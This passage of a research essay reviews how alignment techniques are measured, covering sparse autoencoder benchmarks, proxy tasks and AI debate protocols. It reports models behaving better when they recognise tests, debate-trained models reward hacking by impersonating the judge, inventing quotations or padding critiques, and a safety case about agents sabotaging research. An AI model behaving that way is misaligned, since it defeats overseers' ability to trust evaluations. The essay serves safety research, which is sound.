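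Kantamneni and colleagues ran a broader test on 113 datasets, with tasks such as recognising basketball players' names or ungrammatical sentences. They tested whether adding SAE probes would help someone who already had five ordinary kinds of probe. For each dataset they picked whichever method did best on validation data and scored it on separate test data. Under normal conditions this procedure picked an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 datasets, and average performance fell slightly. SAE probes also didn't help on average when training data was scarce or unbalanced, and they did worse than ordinary ones when some labels were wrong. They did badly on unfamiliar data too, partly because some features were narrower than they looked. A feature for the phrase "living room" scored 0.99 on English text but 0.64 on a French translation of it.

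The same work shows how much a result can depend on the baseline. At first, all the probes read only the last word of each text, and SAE probes won on 2.2% of datasets. An earlier Anthropic study had found a small advantage for SAEs when the probe could use the whole text. When Kantamneni and colleagues let their SAE probes use the whole text, the win rate rose to 19.6%, but the ordinary probes were still reading only the last word. After they built an ordinary probe that could also use the whole text, the SAE win rate fell to 8.7%.

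They also compared the eight SAE designs as probes. Newer designs did slightly better, but the difference was not statistically significant. More than a year of improvement in reconstruction and sparsity had done little or nothing to make SAEs better probes.

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) tested steering, which means changing a model's activations to influence what it writes. The task was to make Gemma models bring a given concept into their answers, and it was repeated for 500 concepts. A language model rated each answer from 0 to 2 on whether it contained the concept, followed the user's instruction and read fluently. These ratings were combined so that a poor result on any of them gave a low overall score. Asking for the concept in the prompt scored 0.894, while steering with SAEs scored 0.165. Even a basic steering method, which takes the average activation on texts that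 contain a concept and subtracts the average on texts that don't, did better than SAEs, at 0.239.

AxBench also tested whether each method could detect the concepts. SAEs scored 0.695, compared with 0.942 for the basic averaging method and 0.914 for a classifier that only counted words. The comparison was uneven because the other two methods could learn from 144 labelled examples per concept, while the researchers had chosen the SAE features by their automatically written descriptions, which are often poor. When Wu and colleagues used the labelled examples to choose the features, the SAE detection score rose to 0.917, but steering did not improve.

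In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) showed that better-chosen features could help with steering too. They used posts from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites where users tag posts by topic, such as "baseball", and looked for SAE features that were active on posts with a particular tag. They kept the 50 best matches that also seemed able to affect the model's output. On several of the sites, steering with these features came close to the AxBench score for LoRA, a lightweight form of fine-tuning. Steering still did worse than prompting.

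Some of this improvement may come from easier concepts, since prompting also did better on the Stack Exchange topics, and the LoRA score was measured on AxBench's original concepts. Easier concepts probably don't explain all of it, because SAEs also nearly caught up with prompting at getting the concept into the answer. However, the method needs labelled data, and SAEs were appealing largely because they could find concepts without it.

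These studies illustrate why both sides of a comparison need equal care. SAEs looked better when Kantamneni and colleagues compared them with a weak baseline, and worse when Wu and colleagues used poorly chosen features. A team that has spent far more time on its own technique than on the baseline will usually find that its technique performs better.

### Measures that random features can pass

*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) suggests that the standard measures were even less informative than they had seemed. The team created artificial activations by adding together features they had chosen, so they knew exactly what an SAE ought to find. Each activation was a list of only 100 numbers, built from about 20 of 3,200 possible features. Some features were common and others rare, as researchers believe they are in real models. The team tested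 four leading SAE designs and gave each the right number of features and the right sparsity.

All four designs had an explained variance of about 0.71. Explained variance is a common measure of reconstruction, where 1 is a perfect copy and 0 is no better than always guessing the average activation. Researchers would normally consider 0.71 reasonably good. But three of the designs found only 7–9% of the true features, nearly all of them common ones, while the fourth, TopK, found 43%. In an easier version where all the features were equally common, TopK found 99.9% of them. A similar design, BatchTopK, found 3 of the 3,200 and still had an explained variance of about 0.67.

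The researchers then turned to real language models, where nobody knows the true features. They trained SAEs as usual but kept part of each one random. In the version that came closest to an ordinary SAE, every decoder direction started random and had to stay fairly close to its starting point. If the standard measures detect whether an SAE has found real features, an ordinary SAE should do much better than a partly random one. The ordinary SAE did only slightly better on most measures and no better on one.

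| Measure | Ordinary SAE | Partly random SAE |
|---|---|---|
| Explained variance | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| How well a description predicts when a feature is active | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Detecting a concept with few features | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Changing one fact without disturbing others | 0.72 | 0.73 |

The "partly random" directions could still turn by up to about 37 degrees from where they started, which leaves considerable room for learning. When Korznikov and colleagues fixed the directions completely, explained variance fell to 0.58 and the SAEs became clearly worse at changing facts, though they could still detect concepts about as well. They present their results as a criticism of the measures, not of SAEs in general.

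*Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) examined the measures in SAEBench, the standard set of tests for sparse autoencoders (SAEs). One test trains a classifier on biased data in which, for example, every doctor is male. It then switches off the SAE features most associated with gender and measures how much of the bias disappears. Chanin built a perfect SAE for some artificial data, and this test ranked it below 11 of 35 trained SAEs. At some settings, this test and a related one gave SAEs lower scores the longer they trained.

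Other measures were too noisy to guide small improvements. Chanin trained four SAEs that differed in a single setting, repeated the training three times, and applied 34 measures. Only seven could reliably distinguish differences between the designs from chance, and four of those measured reconstruction. Reconstruction error gave the cleanest results, with smooth, repeatable curves, which may help explain why researchers relied on it for so long. But the artificial data showed that an SAE could score well on it and still miss most of the true features.

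### Setting SAEs aside and bringing them back

The negative SAE results of 2025 came from tasks where people already knew which concept they wanted to detect or control, as Peng and colleagues pointed out a few months later. They argue that SAEs are better at finding concepts nobody had thought to look for. In one study, researchers used an SAE to generate a long list of concepts that might predict how much attention a news headline gets, then kept the ones that did. This produced more statistically significant hypotheses than several other methods, including asking a language model. In another, researchers used a close relative of an SAE to show that a model writing a rhyming couplet represented "rabbit", the word that would end the second line, before it started writing that line.

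SAEs might be better suited to exploration than to detecting known concepts. An SAE's copy of an activation always loses some information, which makes a known concept harder to detect. An unreliable feature also does less harm in exploration, because people can check the resulting idea another way. But discovery needs baselines too. Kantamneni and colleagues used an SAE feature to discover that a well-known grammar dataset contained many wrong labels, then found that an ordinary probe would have revealed the same problem.

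According to *Circuits Updates* (2026), Anthropic now uses SAEs for this kind of exploration. Its researchers take transcripts in which a model behaved worryingly and look for the features that were active, such as ones related to distress or to recognising a test. This is cumbersome, since a short transcript can produce thousands to millions of feature activations, many of them about things like grammar. In a preliminary experiment, researchers trained an SAE on the average activation over each turn of a conversation. A language model judged that the new features described a turn more completely 77% of the time. But a particular turn could be picked out from a group of ten with only 74% accuracy using the new features, compared with 95% using ordinary SAE features.

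Google DeepMind's decision to set SAE research aside looks reasonable. The team kept SAEs for debugging and exploration, and said it might return to the research if it found an especially promising direction or if others fixed some of the main flaws. The 2026 results on measures support its doubts about the earlier signs of progress. The steering result suggests that some of the weakness came from how people chose features, which further effort could fix. Anthropic mostly uses SAEs for the purpose DeepMind had left open, so its work doesn't show that DeepMind gave up too early on the others. A team that sets a technique aside should write down which purpose the technique failed at, or people may later take that failure as a reason to ignore it for every task.

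### Proxy tasks and the case for weaker measures

Nanda's team now begins a project with the real goal and then looks for a proxy task, which is a measurable task on today's models that stands in for that goal. If the goal is to stop future models from behaving differently when people test them, for example, a proxy task would be to find a current model that does this and make it stop. The team judges a proxy task by asking whether success at it would convince them that they were closer to the goal. Reconstruction error fails this test, because a lower error convinced nobody that models had become easier to understand.

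The second part of the rule is to try the simplest methods first, such as changing the prompt, reading the model's written reasoning or training a linear probe. Researchers should develop more complicated methods only if these fail. The team allows curiosity-driven work within a time limit, but wants that to end in a proxy task as well.

Proxy tasks can mislead too. Google DeepMind gives the example of a lie detector that only catches a lie when the model writes something like "I should lie now". It could score perfectly on a benchmark of such cases and still miss every lie from a model that plans more carefully. The more a team optimises for one proxy task, the more likely its method is to rely on that task's quirks, so the team needs to keep testing the method on other data.

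In *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, OpenAI researcher Gao (2025) defends the older aim of fully understanding how neural networks work. Gao compares this to using a debugger on a faulty program instead of adding print statements and guessing. Someone who knows why a safety method works is also more likely to notice when it is about to fail on a new kind of AI system.

Gao agrees that researchers need good measures but thinks the best ones are too strict to guide the work yet. One strict test of an explanation would be to replace a model's real activations with ones predicted from the explanation and check whether the model still works as well. Every existing technique scores exactly zero on the strictest tests of this kind, so those tests can't distinguish a technique that is getting closer to success from one that will never succeed. Gao therefore wants researchers to use weaker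 measures for now and move to stricter ones as their techniques improve.

Gao cites smaller circuits as an example of progress. A circuit is the part of a network responsible for a particular behaviour. In 2022, researchers found a circuit for one simple behaviour with more than two dozen attention heads (components that move information between words), each with 64 channels. Gao's team can now explain behaviours of roughly similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons, and its circuits pass a somewhat stricter test. However, the team trained new models to be easy to understand, whereas the 2022 researchers studied an existing one.

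Some readers of the post doubted the goal itself. One thought that no person could ever keep all the detail of an AI system in mind, and that even approximate explanations had proved difficult because networks can compensate when researchers switch a part off. Another commenter supported Gao, arguing that simpler methods may stop being useful once developers rely on them. A model trained to avoid setting off a detector may learn to hide the signs the detector looks for.

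The two sides disagree less about measurement than about how long to continue when the only improvement is on a weak measure. A proxy task can itself test understanding. In one study, for example, researchers trained a model to have a hidden goal and asked other researchers to find it. Google DeepMind also accepts that full understanding might be possible with enough time.

Gao is right that a technique in its first year may need a weak measure, because a score of zero doesn't help researchers improve it. But reconstruction error was also a weak measure, and people tracked it for a long time without learning much about what they wanted to know. A weak measure is useful if progress on it leads to progress on the strict one. A team can check this by using the weak measure for everyday work and running the strict one every few months. If the weak score keeps rising for a year while the strict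 one stays at zero, the team should look for a different weak measure before concluding that the technique is improving.

### Models that recognise the test

A score can also improve because the model has become better at recognising tests. When Anthropic ran its existing alignment tests on Claude Sonnet 4.5, the rate of misaligned behaviour unexpectedly dropped to 0%. According to Google DeepMind, the model had become much better at noticing tests and behaved especially well when it noticed one.

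A team at Anthropic led by Jack Lindsey used a single pair of contrasting prompts to find a direction in the model's activations that corresponded to this awareness. When the researchers subtracted that direction while the model was running, the rate of misaligned behaviour rose from 0% to roughly 8%, which showed that the original 0% was misleading. SAEs did no better than this simple method. The 8% is only an estimate of the rate outside tests. The true rate could be higher because the subtraction only partly removed the awareness, or lower because interfering with a model's activations can itself cause bad behaviour.

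Test awareness is especially troublesome for anyone studying a trend. Suppose, as a made-up example, that a model misbehaves in 10% of cases when it doesn't recognise a test and never when it does. If m is the rate of misbehaviour outside tests and r is the share of tests that the model recognises, then

measured rate = m × (1 − r)

If small, medium and large models recognise 20%, 50% and 90% of the tests, the measured rates are 8%, 5% and 1%. The technique appears to improve with scale, although the models' behaviour outside the tests has not changed.

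The team with the checker could have the same problem when it tests whether the checker catches a model that hides its own errors. If the model recognises the test, it may write honest work, and the number of missed errors would then fall even if the checker had not improved.

### A checklist for a measure

Chanin proposes five criteria for a good SAE measure. It should agree with the truth where it is known, rise during training, give the same result when repeated, distinguish better SAEs from worse ones, and not depend on arbitrary settings. The team with the checker can use these criteria, with some additions, to help decide whether its own measure is good enough.

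1. Would a perfect score help with the real purpose? Finding every planted arithmetic slip is of little use if the aim is to catch invalid arguments.
2. Does the measure rank known cases correctly? The team can score a deliberately broken checker and one that has the answers. If the broken one does nearly as well as the real one, the measure is too weak.
3. Is the improvement larger than the noise? The team can run the same checker five times and calculate the standard deviation of the scores. By Chanin's method, two single scores then need to differ by about four standard deviations before the difference is reliable.
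4. Does the result survive changes that shouldn't matter, such as the order of the documents?
5. Has the baseline had the same data, information and tuning as the checker?
6. Is there room for the score to move? If every version gets 0% or 99%, the test can't show a trend.
7. Does the improvement also appear on unfamiliar documents, including ones with errors that nobody planted?
8. Could any of the models involved recognise the test? If so, the team needs a version that is harder to recognise, or a way to suppress the recognition, before it compares models of different sizes.

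## Finding out why the technique is weak

With a good measure, the team can see how weak its checker is, but not whether the cause is a bottleneck or a ceiling. To look for the cause, the team can replace one part of the technique with a perfect version, search for a failure that scale would not fix, or ask where added computation would enter.

### Replace one part with a perfect one

Most techniques have several parts. The team can often replace one part with a version that makes no mistakes, leave the rest unchanged, and see how much the result improves. The replacement only has to work in the experiment, so it can be an answer key or a slow human expert.

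In a made-up example, the checker first picks out suspicious passages and then decides whether each one contains an error. It picks out 35% of the faulty passages and recognises the error in six out of seven of those, so it catches 30% of errors overall. The team then hands it every faulty passage, mixed in with sound ones, and it catches 86% of the errors. When an expert instead judges the passages the checker originally picked out, the total rises only to 35%. The search is therefore the bottleneck, and improving the decision step alone would help little.

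The replacement has to be close to perfect, or a poor result will be misleading. For example, Wu and colleagues tried better-chosen SAE features and steering did not improve, so the choice of features seemed not to matter until Jørgensen and Hansen chose them in another way.

A fault in one part can also make it hard to see the benefit of fixing another. If the search and the decision step both fail on the same hard errors, fixing only one changes little, so the team should try replacing both. If the result is still too low when every part is perfect, the design itself is limiting the technique. A large gain shows where the weakness is, but not that anyone can build the better part.

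### Look for a failure that scale would not fix

The Alignment Research Center uses a process it calls the builder-breaker method. One researcher, the builder, proposes a method for training an AI system. Another, the breaker, describes a plausible situation in which the method would fail. The builder then changes the proposal, and they repeat this until one of them is stuck. The breaker doesn't need to run an experiment or show that the failure is likely, because the center wants methods that work even in the worst case.

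To find a ceiling, the breaker also has to ask whether the failure would survive a much larger model and much more data. Suppose the checker misses an error because it hasn't learned an obscure theorem. A larger model might have learned it, so this is a bottleneck. If a paper reports invented measurements and nothing else in the text conflicts with them, the failure is a ceiling, because no checker that reads only the text can catch it, whatever its size. The builder could give the checker the raw data, but that changes the technique.

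Farquhar and colleagues' proof about contrast-consistent search is an especially strong argument for a breaker to have, because it holds at any scale. Most breakers have only a plausible story about how a technique could fail. That story can be wrong, and even if it is correct, the failure it describes may be rare. For example, a checker that can never catch invented data could still be very useful if most serious errors are of other kinds.

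### Ask where extra computation would enter

Jacob Steinhardt's essay *Scalable End-to-End Interpretability* responds partly to Google DeepMind's argument for proxy tasks and Gao's argument for full understanding. Steinhardt wants researchers to train AI assistants to interpret networks. The researchers would choose a task, such as predicting a network's behaviour from its activations, that an assistant could do well only by learning something about the network's internals.

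Steinhardt's example is the predictive concept decoder. An encoder compresses a model's activations into a short list of concepts, and a decoder answers questions about the model's behaviour from that list alone. Researchers first train the system on many activations paired with the model's outputs, then fine-tune it to answer users' questions. People can inspect the list to see what an answer was based on.

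Steinhardt calls this approach "scalable by design" because there is a natural way to put more computation and data into the assistant. Tracing circuits by hand offers no similar way to scale. A team can apply the same criterion to its own technique by listing what would have to increase for it to improve, and what each item costs. The checker could use a larger model, more time per document and more planted errors, all of which a team can buy. It might also need real errors confirmed by experts, which will stay expensive.

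A technique can meet this criterion and still fail, as contrast-consistent search did. Steinhardt's assistants have an advantage because researchers can compare an assistant's predictions with what the model does. It is harder to check at scale whether the concepts help people understand anything. Steinhardt suggests rewarding the assistant for improving a person's performance, using another language model to approximate the person. This works only if the approximation is good.

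### How AI debate is supposed to work

AI debate is a good example for all three procedures, because researchers have suspected since 2020 that it has a ceiling, and experiments on it have given mixed results.

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed debate as a way to train AI systems on questions too complicated for people to judge directly. Two agents take turns making short statements about a question, and a person decides which agent gave the most true and useful information. The game is zero-sum, and the agents learn by playing it against copies of themselves, much as programs have learned Go.

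Debate should help because the judge only has to settle a small part of the disagreement. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a large change to a program. One debater writes the change, and the other claims that a function returns a wrong value. The first defends the function by tracing it step by step. The second objects to one step, which relies on a library, and they end up disagreeing about which version of the library is installed. The judge can look that up without understanding the rest of the code.

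Narrowing down like this is powerful in theory. If two debaters disagree about the result of a calculation with a million steps, they can repeatedly ask which half of the remaining steps contains the mistake, and reach a single step in about 20 rounds. Irving and his co-authors compared debate with classes of problems from complexity theory. A judge working alone can handle questions in NP, where a correct answer comes with a proof short enough to check. With perfect debaters, the same judge can handle anything in PSPACE, which covers problems that a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, even if it takes an astronomical amount of time.

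"AI safety via debate" reports a small experiment with a classifier that saw only a few pixels of each handwritten digit. When two agents competed to convince the classifier, its accuracy rose from 59.4% to 88.9% with six pixels and from 48.2% to 85.2% with four.

All this depends on the truth having an advantage, which *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) calls debate's central assumption. The paper asks whether the assumption holds for statements that are hard to fact-check, and whether people can judge accurately when the debaters are more skilled than the judges at persuasion and deception.

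Debate is partly scalable by Steinhardt's criterion. More computation makes the debaters better, and they can train against each other without new data from people, but a human judge stays the same. So debate improves with scale only if better debaters make the judge's job easier, and they could just as well become better at fooling the judge.

### A suspected ceiling

*Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) reported on debates between people about physics questions. Dishonest debaters kept finding tricks, and the researchers kept changing the rules to stop them. For example, when debaters used ambiguous words and later claimed to have meant something else, the researchers let opponents question a saved copy of the debater who had made the statement. But they had no fix for what they called obfuscated arguments, which are long arguments with a fatal error that neither debater can locate.

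Their simplest illustration is RSA-2048, a number with 617 digits. An honest debater can show that it has smaller factors by running a standard test and proving that the test works. A dishonest debater picks some number X and claims that RSA-2048 has no prime factor below X and none above it. The honest debater knows that one of these claims is false, but the test doesn't show which, and finding out would be a big step towards factoring the number. The dishonest debater can then split each range again, and the honest one will still have to guess which claim is false.

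Checking steps at random doesn't help much. If an argument has N steps and one is wrong, a judge who checks k of them finds the mistake with probability k/N. For 100 checks and a million steps, that is one in 10,000. A long honest argument looks nearly the same to the judge as a flawed one. One debater says the whole argument is very probably right, the other says there must be a mistake somewhere, and every step the judge checks is fine.

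Barnes and Christiano also described a way to build such arguments. The dishonest debater picks a relevant subclaim that would probably be true if the answer were right and has about a 50% chance of being true if it is wrong. The debater argues for that subclaim, then repeats the process with another. After many rounds, a debater defending a wrong answer has accumulated false but plausible claims to build on.

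This problem looks like a ceiling because larger models don't obviously solve it. A more capable dishonest debater can choose subclaims that are too hard for an equally capable opponent. The 2018 result avoided the problem by assuming debaters with unlimited computing power. Barnes and Christiano concluded that, with ordinary debaters, people can essentially trust only arguments that the debaters have enough computing power to verify. They did not think the RSA example would defeat debate, since a judge might notice that one argument involves a much harder problem than the other. They were more worried about their physics debates, where they could find no such difference.

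### Removing part of the ceiling

In prover-estimator debate, which Brown-Cohen and colleagues introduced in 2025, the prover, Alice, splits her claim into subclaims. The estimator, Bob, only has to give a probability that each subclaim is true, whereas the second debater previously had to find the false one. Alice then chooses a subclaim to discuss further and says whether Bob's probability for it is too high, too low or about right.

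Alice earns points by predicting Bob's inconsistencies. Suppose Bob said a claim was 90% likely, but his probabilities for its subclaims imply 60%. Alice gains points if she said 90% was too high and loses points if she said it was too low. In the last round, a human judgment replaces Bob's probabilities.

This removes most of the reward for obfuscation. Suppose Alice makes ten subclaims, one of them is false, and neither debater knows which. Bob can give each a 10% chance of being false. Whichever one Alice picks is probably true, so Bob's estimate is off by only 10 percentage points. If she does the same in the next round, he is off by about one point. Alice gains very little, because she can't point to an estimate that is badly wrong.

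The protocol comes with a proof, under two main assumptions. One is that an honest Alice can correctly answer every subclaim she makes. The other is stability, which means that her conclusion must not depend too delicately on any of the subclaims. A step in an argument is ρ-stable if, whenever each subclaim has at most a probability ε of being wrong,

probability that the conclusion changes ≤ ρ × ε

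For example, take the claim that most studies of a drug found that it works. If two-thirds of the studies support it, a quarter of the supporting studies would have to be wrong before the majority disappeared, which gives ρ = 4. If only 50 out of 99 studies support it, one wrong study is enough to remove the majority, so ρ = 50.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an honest Alice with a stable argument can guarantee herself a minimum reward, and that Bob can on average hold a dishonest Alice below that reward while using not much more computation than she does. However, in the proof, Bob's computation grows about eightfold with each extra subclaim per round, so the result is only useful for arguments that split into a few pieces at a time. The guaranteed reward is also small. With ρ = 4 and a debate five levels deep, it is 1/4,096 of the most that Alice can win in the last round, which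 could be hard for a training process to detect.

Debate needs stability to be useful, but not to be safe. If every argument for a true claim is unstable, Bob can defeat Alice by doubting everything, and the judge rejects the claim. So dishonest obfuscation no longer wins, but some honest arguments lose as well. Commenting on *Prover-Estimator Debate*, Brown-Cohen and Irving's (2025) summary of the work, Barnes praised the work but said it did not solve the examples in her original post. Her problem had always been how to accept honest arguments while rejecting the dishonest ones that resemble them. Later co-authors also found and corrected an error in the definition of stability in an early version of the main theorem.

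*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) gives a later, simpler protocol for the same kind of problem. Bob can either win by showing that Alice's argument is too sensitive to small errors, or choose a subclaim at random, with probabilities he calculates from the argument's structure. If Alice is lying, he has at least a 1/ρ chance in each round of moving from a false claim to a false subclaim, and so at least a 1/ρᵈ chance of doing this for d rounds. Repeating the debate somewhat more than ρᵈ times will therefore almost certainly expose her. Under this protocol, honesty is each debater's best strategy whatever the other does. This holds for every question, whereas the 2025 result held only on average.

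Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol can do fundamentally better if it uses human judgment only by asking for answers. Any such protocol needs on the order of ρᵈ queries to find a flaw. With five rounds, that is about 1,000 queries for ρ = 4 and about 300 million for ρ = 50. To get past this limit, a protocol would have to use extra knowledge about how human judgments work, and none has done so yet.

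### Can models learn to play this way?

These proofs describe what ideal players would do. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) argues that theories of scalable oversight should focus mainly on learning, because the goal is to train a model to give correct answers and to check that it does.

In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) tried to train models in prover-estimator debate on questions about long stories. They trained the estimator to give accurate probabilities and rewarded the prover for finding the estimator's mistakes. Neither learned much. The estimator's accuracy stayed around 60%, and its probabilities in a sample debate were all near 50%. The prover barely changed during training, and it often produced subclaims that had little to do with the claim it was defending.

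Guan and Hou conclude that the failure reflects a basic mismatch between the theory's incentives and how models learn, not just a lack of scale. Their evidence is weak. The models had 1, 3 and 8 billion weights, and the largest trained for only 120 steps. Training a model that can't split a claim into relevant parts doesn't test whether the incentives work. Guan and Hou list small models and limited computing power among their study's limitations.

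They also suggest a better experiment, a version of the replacement test. Researchers would train the estimator alone until its probabilities were accurate, then freeze it and train only the prover. They would use subclaims that a program can check, so that the judge's mistakes could not affect the result. If a capable prover still failed to learn, the case for a ceiling would be much stronger.

### Experiments with judges

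Most experiments on debate have used simpler protocols and tested whether a judge becomes more accurate. In 2022, Alicia Parrish and colleagues gave judges multiple-choice questions about passages too long to read properly in the time allowed, along with arguments other people had written for different answers. Neither one nor two rounds of argument made the judges significantly more accurate.

In 2023 Julian Michael and colleagues tested debate with skilled human debaters who could read a story and judges who could not. The judges were right 84% of the time after a debate and 74% after consultancy, in which one person argues for an answer with no opponent. When copies of GPT-4 debated instead, debate showed no advantage over consultancy. A year later, Akbir Khan and colleagues got better results from AI debaters on the same kind of task. After debates, model judges who could not see the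 story were right 76% of the time and human judges 88%, compared with 48% and 60% when they had no help.

These judges lacked the evidence, but the debaters could quote it. Also in 2024, Zachary Kenton and others at Google DeepMind extended the tests to mathematics, coding and logic problems in which the judge could see everything the debaters saw. Debate still did better than consultancy, but it did not consistently beat letting the judge answer alone. Much of the earlier benefit probably came from giving judges information they lacked. Debate can remove that bottleneck, but a judge who has all the information and can't tell what follows from it has a different one.

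Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, studied when debate helps with this harder problem. One model proposes a solution, a critic agrees or disagrees with it, and a weaker model, the judge, decides whether the solution is correct. They used 976 programming problems and 120 visual puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, all with known answers. Their score averages how well the judge recognises right answers and how well it recognises wrong ones, so a judge can't do well by accepting everything.

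| Debaters and judge | Task | Gain over consultancy, in points | Judge checked the solution itself: consultancy | Same, in debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | 15.7 | 100% | 100% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | 14.0 | 88% | 91% |
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 7.3 to 14.0, depending on the prompt | 99% | 98% |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | Code | 1.4 (not significant) | 82% | 31% |
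| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 (not significant) | 67% | 53% |

Debate helped in three of the five pairings, mostly by stopping judges from accepting wrong solutions. In those three, the critic was better than the unaided judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones. In the other two it was no better, so it could not help the judge. The judges in those two pairings also tended to summarise the critic's statements instead of checking them. Nearly all the benefit came from the critic's first statement, and further rounds added nothing measurable.

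Five pairings are too few to establish a rule, as Elasky and colleagues acknowledge. They also can't separate the two explanations, because the weak critics and the careless judges occurred together. The replacement test could do so by giving the gpt-oss judge critiques from a critic that is always right. If the judge became accurate, the critic was the bottleneck, but if the judge kept summarising and getting answers wrong, the judge was the bottleneck.

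In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) had 507 people and eight models judge questions about little-known scientific and technological developments, each with two possible answers. About half the human judges started with a mistaken general belief about the topic. After they read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, their accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. With consultancy, accuracy stayed about the same, at 51.3% before and 48.8% after. When the researchers combined several people's judgments and gave more weight to confident ones, accuracy rose from 45.8% to 65.3%.

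The human result is encouraging because the effect is in the right direction. But the judges were right only 57.6% of the time, when guessing would have given 50%, so they are still far from reliable enough to supervise anything important.

Results for model judges were mixed. GPT-5.2 improved from 84.8% to 90.4%, most of the other commercial models did not change significantly, and the small open model Gemma-3-4B fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. In some experiments, the researchers told the models to hold a true or false belief about the topic. In these, Gemini 2.5 Pro improved from 50.3% to 60.1%, but Claude Sonnet 4 did not improve, and the Claude judges told to hold false beliefs became slightly less accurate. These results are hard to interpret because a model that keeps a belief after hearing good arguments against it may just be following its instructions.

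### Training on debate

The 2018 proposal was about training, but until recently hardly anyone had tested the training with capable models. Training puts much more pressure on the judge, because a model rewarded whenever the judge accepts its answer may learn to exploit the judge's mistakes, which is called reward hacking.

In 2026, the research group Arcadia Alignment tested a substitute for training that takes less compute. It sampled 50 solutions to each problem and kept the ones that a weaker judge rated highest. On some tasks, stronger selection made the chosen solutions more convincing but less often correct. Showing the judge a critique of each solution counteracted this. Choosing the most effective critiques was not clearly better than using ordinary ones, though 28 questions may have been too few to detect a small effect.

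In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a model in the class of Gemini 2.5 Flash on competition mathematics, with the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as a fixed judge. In the baseline, the model wrote a solution and the judge decided whether the answer was right. The model soon learned to cheat. By 30% of the way through training, about 90% of its solutions contained text that impersonated the judge or another participant. Its rewards kept rising while its accuracy fell.

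In the debate version, the same model also learned to play Bob, who criticises Alice's solution and is rewarded when the judge rejects it. The judge's accuracy stayed roughly steady for much longer, and Alice's accuracy stayed near its peak, which was 74.7% compared with 72.6% for the baseline. The stability matters more than the two extra points because, on real tasks, developers have no answer key to show when accuracy has started to fall, so they can't stop training at the best moment.

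Two of the experiments by Kenton and colleagues work as replacement tests. In one, they used an answer key instead of the judge to reward Alice, and her accuracy peaked at 77.3%. A perfect judge would therefore have added 4.7 points to the baseline, and debate recovered about 45% of that. The errors that remained with the answer key have some other cause, such as the limits of the model or of the training.

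In the other, they trained Bob with the correct answers. He learned to judge solutions accurately when that was his task, but improved only slowly when his task was to convince the judge of the truth. So Bob could find out what was true but had difficulty getting the judge to believe it. Kenton and colleagues suggest that the judge may have been too hard to persuade, or its verdicts too noisy to learn from.

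Bob also learned to exploit the judge. When his critiques could be any length, he wrote longer and longer ones and won almost every debate. Limits of up to 150 words stopped this, but also kept him from explaining subtle mistakes properly. Kenton and colleagues think debaters will learn to exploit the judge with today's models and protocols unless something restrains them.

Wells and colleagues (2026), who trained debaters on mathematics at about the same time, did see this happen. Their debaters' solutions became more accurate, but the critic learned to win with spurious objections, and the judge got worse. Kenton and colleagues think the set-up may explain the difference. Wells and colleagues' model could already solve most of their problems, and Kenton and colleagues believe this led the team to weaken it by restricting how long it could reason. The judge's strength may also explain the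 difference. When Kenton and colleagues weakened their own judge, Bob began to invent quotations from Alice's solutions, and the judge often believed him. Letting Alice reply made up for much of this.

### Which of debate's weaknesses look removable

Weak critics are the most clearly fixable problem. Debate helped the more capable pairings that Elasky and colleagues tested, and developers are making models better at finding mistakes anyway. However, a better critic helps little if the judge has improved just as much, because the benefit depends on the critic's advantage over the judge. Careless judges look fixable too, since some models already check a critic's claims and developers could train others to do so.

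Judge hacking is harder to classify. It is a bottleneck that people have so far partly removed in one setting. Word limits and extra replies worked in the experiments by Kenton and colleagues, but those experiments used mathematics problems with definite answers and a critic only moderately more capable than the judge. Oversight generally gets harder as that gap widens. Nobody knows whether a few rules would also work against a far more persuasive debater on a question of policy or research strategy.

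An 8-billion-parameter model could not learn prover-estimator debate in 120 steps. That failure should count as a bottleneck until somebody repeats the experiment with strong models, and it would be a mistake to abandon the protocol because of it.

Unstable arguments put a ceiling on any protocol that only asks the judge for answers. How much this matters depends on how many important questions have no stable argument, and there is very little evidence about that. Stable arguments exist when a claim has enough independent evidence behind it, as many scientific claims do. A long proof in which every step is essential is unstable, although in mathematics a computer can often check the proof. Barnes suggests that a future protocol might detect when the debaters understand a subject well enough to know where a mistake would be, and accept their unstable arguments in those cases. Developing such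 a protocol would take design effort, not scale.

Debate also can't check knowledge that has no argument behind it. Barnes and Christiano distinguish between what a model works out step by step and what it picks up from patterns in data, as an experienced doctor may recognise an illness without being able to say how. If no chain of steps that a person could follow leads to the conclusion, the debaters have no steps to dispute. Larger models may well have more knowledge of this kind.

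The judge's biases also limit debate. Asked about judges who consistently misjudge certain kinds of claim, Irving pointed out that debate is a shortcut for a huge evaluation in which people would judge every branch of the argument. If their judgments are biased, the full evaluation could also give the wrong answer, and even a perfect shortcut would only reach the same answer faster. He thinks some protocols might tolerate some kinds of bias, but calls this a big issue that needs more work.

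Whether these ceilings are low enough to matter depends on the target. In *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, Buhl, Pfau and colleagues list four things developers would have to show before relying on debate to keep an AI research agent from sabotaging its work: the agent has become good at debate, being good at debate means it is mostly honest, it will stay honest after deployment, and the setting tolerates some errors. If arguments are unstable or judges are biased, an agent could be good at debate without being mostly honest. A developer can accept that risk when using debate to review ordinary code, where tests and other reviewers can catch what it misses, but not when relying on it to approve a single irreversible decision, even with larger debaters.

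## Testing at several sizes and fitting a curve

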